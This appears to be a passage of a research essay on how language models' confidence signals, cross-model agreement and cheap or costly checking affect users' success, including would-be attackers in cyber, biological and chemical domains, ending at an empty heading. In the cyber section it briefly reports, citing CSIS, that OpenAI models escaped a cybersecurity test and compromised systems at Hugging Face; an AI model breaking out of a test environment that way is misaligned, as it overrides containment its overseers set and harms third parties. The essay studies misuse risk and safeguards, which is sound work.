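Repeated answers cannot expose an error that a model makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that any signal from a single model has this limit. The paper proposes running the answer through a second model and treating it as suspect if that model assigns its words a low probability. Only the second model has to provide token probabilities. The argument is too strong if it means that a model's own signals never catch confident errors, since self-verification reached an AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge. But it does explain why a second model can provide information that more answers from the first cannot.

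Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use text alone. They measure how similar one model's answers are in meaning to those of other models:

- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

This total is the sum of how much the model disagrees with itself and how much more it disagrees with the other models than with itself. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and the others give different answers, the first part is zero and the second is large.

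Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two from each. Average AUROC was higher with five models on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, adding other models raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old. The method works best when a question has one right answer that models word in similar ways. It did worst on summaries, where several different answers can be good, so disagreement is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

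### Why agreement can mislead

All these comparisons depend on wrong answers disagreeing. Suppose that three models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and a user keeps only the answers on which all three agree. If the models err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options:

- chance that all three are right = 0.6³ = 21.6%
- chance that all three choose the same wrong option = 3 × (0.4 / 3)³ = 0.7%

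The user keeps about 22 answers, and 97% of them are right. Now suppose that a shared misconception causes all three models to give the same wrong answer on 10 of the questions. Each still gets 60 right overall, so each is right on two-thirds of the other 90. The models now agree on the right answer to 90 × (2/3)³ = 26.7 questions, and on a wrong answer to just over 10.

| Questions with a shared error | Answers kept | Right answers kept | Selective accuracy |
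|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 97% |
| 10 | 37.0 | 26.7 | 72% |
| 20 | 53.9 | 33.8 | 63% |

The models agree more often as shared errors increase, so a user who found agreement reassuring would become more confident as the answers got worse. Adding models doesn't solve the problem. With five models, selective accuracy rises to 99.8% if errors are independent, but it falls to 54% with 10 shared errors, because an extra model can disagree with a right answer but always repeats a shared error. The example exaggerates the damage, because there are also easy questions that real models all get right.

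The same reasoning applies to repeated answers from one model. Collecting more of them gives a better estimate of how often the model produces its most common answer, but no information about whether that answer is true.

Ding found signs that models from different companies make the same errors. Of 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about five such matches, given how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. The published figures imply that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model agreed, they were wrong between about a fifth and just under half of the time. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about half of the GPQA questions,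 so checking for agreement between models from different companies helped, but not nearly enough for a project that one error would ruin.

These numbers are rough because they come from only 46 questions, and some of the shared errors may not be errors. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer listed as correct, and good models would agree on those. Models may also share training data, popular misconceptions or a habit of avoiding certain option letters. The GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, rather than the 25% expected without a preference, so part of their agreement on multiple-choice tests may come from the order of the options. Someone who compares several chatbots, as participants in the novice study did, usually can't tell a shared error from independent confirmation.

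### How post-training changes the signals

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on human ratings or graded answers. This post-training can make a model more accurate but its confidence less informative, as OpenAI's result for GPT-4 suggested. A likely reason is that rewarding right answers leads a model to concentrate its probability on one answer. Suppose a model gives its most common answer nine times in ten on one question and six times in ten on another. If training makes it give that answer every time on both questions, its most common answers stay the same, but a user can no longer tell which is less reliable. Ding suggests, but does not test, that something similar explains GPT-4.1's high agreement.

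Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their three models with a reward for accuracy alone, then measured the signals again. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points for every combination of model and question set. AUROC changed little in most cases for the two Qwen models, but for Llama 3.1 8B, token probability, self-verification and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

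Users were usually no worse off when confidence signals weakened. AURC, which reflects both how many answers are right and how well confidence ranks them, improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and confidence method. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a developer who saw it fall after training could wrongly conclude that the model had become less useful to someone who filters its answers.

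After post-training, the model's internal activations also retain information about whether its answers are right that its text no longer shows. In the same experiments, a small classifier used these activations to predict whether an answer was right. Once the researchers had refitted it after post-training, it kept most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This method requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, which users of downloadable models have but customers of closed models do not.

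### What hiding token probabilities achieves

Some developers already withhold token probabilities, as Zong and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They may have other reasons, such as making a model harder to copy. None of these studies measures how much withholding token probabilities hinders filtering, but their results suggest that filtering would lose little accuracy on short factual questions, where semantic entropy beat token probability by a wide margin. It may lose more on multiple-choice questions, where the total score did well for Qwen-7B.

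The clearer gain for developers is that filtering requires several replies instead of one, although five captured most of the benefit for the on-device model. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped collecting answers once they agreed needed about 20 per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors. Repeated requests also leave a pattern in the developer's records, which could help a company that monitors for misuse. Users can run an open model such as Qwen-7B on their own computers, where the developer has no such record and the token probabilities are available anyway.

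A model's consistent errors are a greater obstacle to a user than missing token probabilities. If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, it has put most of its probability on that answer, so showing the user that probability would make the error look more reliable.

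## Errors in procedures of many steps

A procedure may work only if every step is right. A model that answers most single questions correctly can therefore still fail at most many-step procedures, and a small gain in accuracy on each step can greatly improve its chance of completing a procedure.

### How errors compound

If each step is right with probability p, and an error in one step makes errors in the others neither more nor less likely, then:

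- chance that all n steps are right = pⁿ

At 90% accuracy, ten steps all succeed 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a procedure can be before the chance of success falls to a given level s:

- number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance that ten steps all succeed | Length at which success falls to 50% |
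|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | about 69 steps |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% adds nine points to a test score but makes it feasible to complete procedures about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula behind this estimate assumes that accuracy is constant, errors are independent and nobody corrects mistakes.

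Errors often cluster because some procedures are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right in half of all ten-step procedures and 82% in the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it now completes 48% of the procedures (82% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones). For a given average accuracy, clustering raises the share of procedures completed, because several errors fall in the same procedure instead of each spoiling a different one.

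Retries can help even more. If a user sees at once that a step has failed, and a second try has an independent 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step procedure 90% of the time. If the user can see the failure only at the end, they have to start again, and three full attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success.

These figures overstate the benefit if the model repeats its mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, which tests AI agents. When agents attempted the same task several times, they either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

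### Flags on individual steps

Now suppose that the model flags doubtful steps. The flags catch 80% of the wrong steps and also mark 10% of the right ones. At 90% accuracy, the steps divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9% | 81% |
| Wrong | 8% | 2% |

The model flags 17% of steps, or 1.7 out of ten on average. If the user can repair every flagged step, only the unflagged errors remain, so step success rises to 98% and the ten-step procedure succeeds 82% of the time instead of 35%. The relative gain is larger for longer procedures. With 50 steps, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 36%, and the user has to repair 8.5 steps on average.

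Repairs can also fail. If the user replaces each flagged answer with one that is right with probability r, then:

- step success = 0.81 + 0.17r

This exceeds the original 0.90 only when r is above 0.09 / 0.17, or about 0.53, which is the share of flagged answers that were already right.

| Chance that a repair succeeds (r) | Step success | Chance that ten steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 86% | 22% |
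| 0.53 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 93% | 48% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 69% |
| 1.00 | 98% | 82% |

Flags therefore help a user committed to one procedure only if the user has a more accurate source than the flagged answers. The same model may not be one. It is right on 90% of all steps but only 53% of flagged ones, so asking it again doesn't help if its second answers are no better than its first. A user who knows that r is low can keep the flagged answers, and the flags then do no harm, as Blackwell's theorem implies.

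A user who can choose among several procedures benefits from flags even if they can't correct the flagged steps. If errors and flags are independent from step to step, a ten-step procedure is entirely right 78% of the time when it has no flags and 23% of the time when it has two. But only 16% of procedures have no flags, so a user who accepts only those rejects the other 84%.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of selection on AI agents. They trained a small model, Scout, to judge agents' work step by step, then used it to choose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the success rate rose from 81.8% for a randomly chosen attempt to 90.2% for the one Scout chose. On BixBench, which tests biological data analysis, it rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%,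 even with 16 attempts to choose from.

Confidence in a whole procedure should also reflect its weakest steps. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) check scientific claims by splitting them into conditions, and accept a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. But their confidence score comes from the critical condition with the most one-sided evidence. Filtering by this score still cut errors substantially on their tests, and the score makes sense for rejecting claims, since one contradicted condition is enough to reject a claim. For a ten-step procedure, however, the score could be high because of a single well-supported step.

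### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length by the time a human would need, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of it. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half of the time:

- chance of success = 0.5^(task length / half-life)

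In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and an agent is 99% reliable only on tasks up to about one-seventieth of its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that the model fitted METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause failure, and that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

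The half-life model fits the data imperfectly. If the failure rate were constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that they are only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord withdrew the constant-rate assumption in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher's analysis suggested that the failure rate falls during a task for every AI model tested. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones, where users might hope for near-perfect reliability.

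Zhao argues that METR's success curves cannot show whether the failure rate changes during a task. A rate that falls within each task can produce the same curve as a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant rates, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025, or a mixture of tasks with rising rates. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier dataset, they are evidence against a constant or falling rate, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later dataset, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can extrapolate from short procedures to long ones.

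### Errors that lead to further errors

Experiments that control each step avoid some of these problems. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total, adding one value per turn. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, yet their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy fell further. Larger models were just as vulnerable to this, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not.

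Accuracy doesn't fall equally for every kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in recognising items seen earlier became more common as the task grew longer, while accuracy in processing the current item stayed stable. Average accuracy per step doesn't show such differences. Detecting them requires a record of each step, like the one kept in a laboratory trial with novices.

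Rahman and colleagues found that errors clustered strongly in 2,416 attempts at software and computer-use tasks. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. One error may cause the next, but hard tasks and weak agents would also produce clusters. The figures don't separate these causes.

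If a single error ruins a procedure, later errors don't change the outcome, but anyone trying to repair the procedure has more steps to fix.

An earlier error can also make a model less accurate when it retries a problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models a failed attempt at a problem and asked them to check it before trying again. On 132 graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, fell from 58% to 36%. Telling models that the attempt was wrong usually did not restore their accuracy. GPT-5 was much less affected, losing at most about six percentage points on four sets of competition mathematics problems. These models all reasoned before answering, as did the Qwen3 models that ignored earlier errors in the running-total task. The Qwen3 models may have been able to ignore errors because they were starting a new step,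 whereas these models were retrying a problem with a wrong solution in their context.

A model's confidence may also become misleading when it retries a question it got wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when seven open models had already seen a wrong answer to a question, more than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated it. Seeing an answer also made models more confident, even when that answer was wrong. On a second try, a model can therefore repeat an error it flagged the first time, but without flagging it.

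Starting afresh avoids this only if the error is confined to the agent's record. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in an agent's record from their effects on its surroundings. If a wrong step has already changed something, deleting the record removes evidence of the mistake without undoing the damage.

### Whether models can find the wrong step

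The flags that caught 80% of wrong steps were invented, but real uncertainty signals carry some information about where reasoning fails. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty over its next word was higher, on average, in faulty passages than in sound ones, and rose where the failure began. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked uncertainty about the final answer through each chain of reasoning. Keeping only the 73.7% of chains with steadily falling uncertainty raised accuracy by 5.8 points. This filter helps a user choose among chains but doesn't identify the wrong step.

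The same paper found that, as the reasoning went on, word probabilities became a worse guide to whether the final answer was right. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a plausible early step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear, so a checker working through the steps in order can reject the wrong step. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a method that compares repeated answers flags later steps along with the first wrong one. A user who repairs only a later step leaves the original error in place.

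Models that read a finished record do fairly well on short tasks. In Fan, Ye and colleagues' *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best of 20 models matched human experts' labels of right, neutral or wrong on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of attempts. Even the strongest models tended to mark too many steps as right, which lowers the catch rate in the flag model.

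Results were much worse on the longer tasks that Rahman and colleagues studied, which averaged about 30 steps. The best of six leading models found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software attempts and 32.3% of failed computer-use attempts. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Fan and colleagues also gave credit for recognising error-free attempts. A user who only needs the rough location of a mistake could also accept an answer that is close. Still, the low accuracy fits JEV's weak results on ProtocolQA, where confidence was little help in finding faults in a procedure.

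Agents are also poor at noticing their own mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 38.5% of agents that made a mistake never noticed it, and without an error message or other outside sign, only about one in seven noticed. The layout of the reasoning may matter, since *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models could pinpoint their first error when they reasoned in separate steps, though smaller models missed it more often.

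Finding a wrong step does not show how to correct it. *MMErroR* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that pointing out the faulty step improved their answers only modestly. Telling them what kind of error it was helped more.

A strong model can sometimes provide the repair. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, located errors in incorrect solutions and wrote replacement steps. Another OpenAI model audited 48 of the errors. It confirmed 42 and accepted the repairs to 33 of those, or 69% of the 48. That is above the break-even value of 0.53, but Astra saw only solutions already known to be wrong, so it could not have spoiled a correct one. The audit also relied on a model's judgement and did not count errors that Astra had missed.

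Rahman and colleagues' study of agents shows how much outside feedback can matter. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed errors and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they rarely had such feedback. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, but noticing an error was not enough to correct it.

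## How the cost of checking changes the value of confidence

A software test takes almost no time or money to run and shows immediately whether the code works. When a check is slow or expensive, users have to decide which answers to check. Confidence labels can help them decide, but how much they help depends on how slow or expensive the check is.

### A price for every trial

Suppose a user has the hundred answers from the opening example, 60 of them right, and can find out whether an answer is right only by trying it. A right answer is worth 100 units and a wrong one nothing, and trying either costs c. Without marks, every answer has the same 60% chance of being right, so the user tries all of them or none:

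- gain without marks = 100(60 − c), or 0 if c is above 60

Model B's marks let the user decide separately about the marked half, which contains 48 right answers, and the unmarked half, which contains 12:

- gain from trying the marked half = 4,800 − 50c, which is positive if c is below 96
- gain from trying the unmarked half = 1,200 − 50c, which is positive if c is below 24

| Cost of a trial (c) | Gain without marks | Gain with marks | Value of the marks |
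|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 24 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 800 |
| 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 80 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When c is below 24, the user tries every answer and finds the right ones without the marks. Between 24 and 60, the marks are worth 50(c − 24), because they spare the user 50 trials that cost more than they return. Between 60 and 96, a user without marks would try nothing, and the marks are worth 50(96 − c). Above 96, even a marked answer isn't worth trying.

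A low checking cost, c, makes the marks redundant but doesn't make the model safer. The user's total gain keeps rising as c falls, from 800 at c = 80 to 5,000 at c = 10.

The cost of a trial matters only relative to the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the marks are of no use until a trial costs 240. This assumes that the user can run every trial. A user with time for only ten would find six right answers on average by choosing at random and 9.6 by choosing marked ones, so the marks can be valuable when time is short, even if each trial is cheap.

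### Repeated attempts, with and without a checker

A user who can check answers easily can also keep asking until one works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one right answer, though the user still has to recognise it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on problems with and without automatic checks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. But the extra attempts barely helped in picking out the right answers. When majority vote or a scoring model chose among the answers, the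 best improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Newer models show a similar but less consistent difference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers let each model submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told it whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on success in the other three tests, which covered terminal tasks, mathematics and health questions. In the terminal and mathematics tests, the models could already run code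 to check some of their work.

The results without feedback overstate what a user without a checker would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests, and fell furthest on the health questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a right answer kept it.

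Even a free, perfect checker can't supply an answer that the model never produces. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46.2% of the runs with feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer after being told it was wrong.

Most real checkers also make mistakes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models were more likely to write faulty programs that passed the tests. More attempts cannot remove such errors. When they subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. For a weak model, the best number could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the value of a correct one.

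Suppose a check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If 60% of the answers are right, 94% of those that pass are right. If only 5% are right, as might happen on hard questions, only about 34% of those that pass are right. Confidence labels can therefore remain useful on hard questions even when checking takes little time or money.

### Cyber, biological and chemical trials

The table compares the three domains in general terms. The chemistry row relies on general reasoning because a limited literature search found no published estimates of the cost of checking in that domain.

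| Domain | Main cost of a trial | Delay before the result | What may expose the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Computing time | Often seconds or minutes | A failed attempt that alerts a defender |
| Biology | Skilled work, equipment and materials | Often weeks | Suppliers and laboratory staff |
| Chemistry | Materials and danger to the user | Varies | Purchases and accidents |

Checking takes the least effort in cyber operations. CSIS gives this as one reason that threats are developing faster there, since AI training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and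 the whole set cost less than $20. Finding the text confirms success, so a user has little need for the model's stated confidence.

Repeated attempts can also make up for an unreliable agent. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a task on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the task would take a person 20 hours. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

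If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. However, if the 30% figure comes from three successes in ten attempts, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, five attempts would give only a 30% chance of at least one success.

Longer attempts also help, but with diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of an attempt's computing budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* concluded that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and suggested that it may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. This fits the argument about the cost of checking, although AISI did not test whether better-calibrated confidence could replace the missing feedback.

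AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a failed attempt cost only computing time. Against a defended system, a failure might end the whole project. Suppose a user needs only one answer to work, and each failure has a chance d of alerting a defender who stops all further attempts. If each answer is right with probability p and the user doesn't run out of answers:

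- chance of success = p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

| Chance that a failure ends the project (d) | Success without marks (p = 60%) | Success using marked answers (p = 96%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 100% | 60% | 96% |

Confidence therefore matters more against an alert defender, even when computing costs almost nothing. We don't know how much more, because that depends on how often real defenders notice a failure and act on it in time. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and AISI is developing them. Logging an attack does not necessarily stop it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. According to CSIS, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, which later used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events.

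Defenders also benefit when answers are easy to check. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### Slow and ambiguous failures

CSIS describes a harmless example of how many trials a biological project can need. Researchers used AI to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They filtered the designs by computer, then made and tested nearly 300. Of these, 16 worked, or about one in 18. At that rate, testing a design is worthwhile only if the test costs less than about 5% of what a success is worth. If the researchers could use confidence labels to pick out a group of designs with a 20% success rate, they would need five tests per success instead of 18.

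A failed experiment also doesn't always mean the answer was wrong, because the person may have carried it out badly. Suppose a right answer works only half the time for a particular user and a wrong answer never works. After one failure, an answer from the version of the example without marks still has a 43% chance of being right. In the version with marks, the chance is 92% for a marked answer and 14% for an unmarked one, so the user knows whether to repeat the experiment or look for a different answer.

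But poor skill can also make the marks worthless. When c is 50 and each answer gets one trial, the marks are worth 1,300 to a user who carries out every trial correctly. A user who carries out only half of the trials correctly would lose money even if they tried only the marked answers. This supports the earlier argument that a trained group may gain more from a model than a novice working alone.

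Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that some of these costs are falling because of cheaper materials, standardised kits and easier access to common equipment. It also describes a trial in which all eight participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, with or without Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial was very small and the tasks fairly simple, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of harder work.

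CSIS notes similar physical constraints in chemistry. Some costs, such as buying materials or handling something toxic, apply whether or not the answer is right, so they belong in c. Others, such as an accident that injures the user or attracts attention, arise mainly when the answer is wrong.

Confidence is much more valuable when failures carry an extra cost. Suppose a trial costs only 10, but a wrong answer causes a further loss of 100. Trying all hundred answers would gain 6,000 − 1,000 − 4,000 = 1,000. Trying only the marked half would gain 4,800 − 500 − 200 = 4,100, so the marks are worth 3,100. If trials still cost 10 but failures caused no further loss, the marks would be worth nothing.

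### What would make biological checks cheaper

Cheaper biological checks would first increase the value of confidence, then reduce it. In the hundred-answer example, lowering c from 90 to 60 raises the value of the marks from 300 to 1,800. Lowering c further to 24 reduces that value to zero, while the user's total gain doubles from 1,800 to 3,600. A safeguard that hid a model's confidence would therefore matter most while trials were affordable but too expensive to run on every answer.

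Cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order online, could make checking easier for people without equipment or manual skill, but they also add someone who can see an order and refuse it. A laboratory that screened customers and orders could therefore make checking easier for legitimate researchers while keeping the risk of exposure high for malicious users. CSIS recommends similar screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and reports that the US government has not finished an update to its screening framework that was due in August 2025.

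Simulation and predictive models could reduce the number of physical trials. Suppose a trial costs 60, and a simulation costs 1 and passes every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. A user without marks could simulate all hundred answers and try the 70 that passed, for a gain of 6,000 − 4,200 − 100 = 1,700. That is almost as much as the 1,800 from using Model B's marks alone. Simulating only the marked answers and trying those that pass gives 1,840. A good simulation could therefore replace most of the value of the model's confidence, in which case hiding that confidence would achieve little.

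Existing tools are some way from this. The researchers who designed viruses that infect bacteria filtered thousands of candidates by computer and still needed about 18 physical tests for each success. Predictive tools can also be difficult to use. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a writer with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures and struggled to understand the results. A chatbot could explain the terms, but the writer thought that doing anything useful with the information would still be exhausting without more expertise.

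## What human trials show about users and model errors

A model's confidence can reduce a user's errors only if the user notices it, believes it and acts on it. The earlier calculations mostly assume that users do all three. In 2026, two teams reported trials in which people with little or no laboratory experience used language models on difficult biology tasks. One trial used computer-based tasks and the other used laboratory work. The results show how often novices ended up with wrong answers and how well they recognised their errors, although neither team set out to study the models' confidence. Separate experiments on general-knowledge questions show how people respond to the wording of a model's answers and to getting an answer at all.

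### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices for the computer trial. Ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months and alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one coding task, either with language models or with the internet alone. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours per task. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

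Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without models and over 17% with them, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 41.3% and 10.4%. Novices with models also beat experts without them, who scored 22.2% and 31.0% on the same two tests. However, the experts had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

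The models made no clear difference on one long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Participants received the key paper at the start, so they had to interpret a source rather than find one. This fits the earlier argument that a model helps most when it supplies facts that are hard to get elsewhere. However, the task's instructions also accidentally left out a required part.

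Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, 27.8% to 21.1%, but that part of the trial had only 18 questions, and a few participants found questions from the test posted online in full.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices sometimes relied on the models too little, and report that those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. Reliable confidence labels could help such users keep right answers they would otherwise reject, as well as discard wrong ones. The hundred-answer example leaves out the first benefit. On the molecular biology test, novices scored up to 24 percentage points lower than the models, but the trial doesn't show how much of that gap came from rejecting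 right answers and how much from asking poor questions.

### How well novices knew when they were right

Every half hour, participants gave their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100. A participant might have reached a rating after reading several models' answers, searching the internet and thinking the problem over, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether any model's own confidence tracked correctness.

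Participants with models were more confident at every checkpoint than those without, and most of their ratings fell between 90 and 100. Both groups were badly overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with models and 35% without. Under the earlier rule, an answer with a 45% chance of being right is worth acting on only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.8 times what a right one gains. If a project needed three such answers and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 9% of the time.

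Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants with models were better calibrated, because they were right more often at the same stated confidence. Calibration can improve this way even if participants get no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If everyone in both groups claimed 100% confidence on every answer, the group with more right answers would still have the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

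Better calibration can also come with more confident errors. Suppose that people with models give full confidence to 50 of 100 answers and people without them to 20 (the trial's accuracies are real, but these shares are invented):

| | Fully confident answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With models | 50 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Without models | 20 | 7 | 13 |

The users with models have three times as many right answers to act on as users without them, and twice as many wrong ones. This would help someone whose attempts succeed or fail separately, but someone whose project depends on every answer being right would still almost certainly fail.

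Many participants tried to catch errors. Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify what participants wrote about their work. By this count, 83.1% of participants who had models tried to verify a model's output at least once, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. These percentages fit a group of 77, but the paper reports only 57 participants in total, so it is unclear what they are percentages of. The percentages also don't measure how often a check caught an error.

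The same analysis found that access to models increased the share of responses in which a participant corrected a major error. The estimated increase was 37 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If models help people correct errors, average accuracy on single questions would understate what a patient user can achieve, even without confidence labels.

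### Novices in a laboratory

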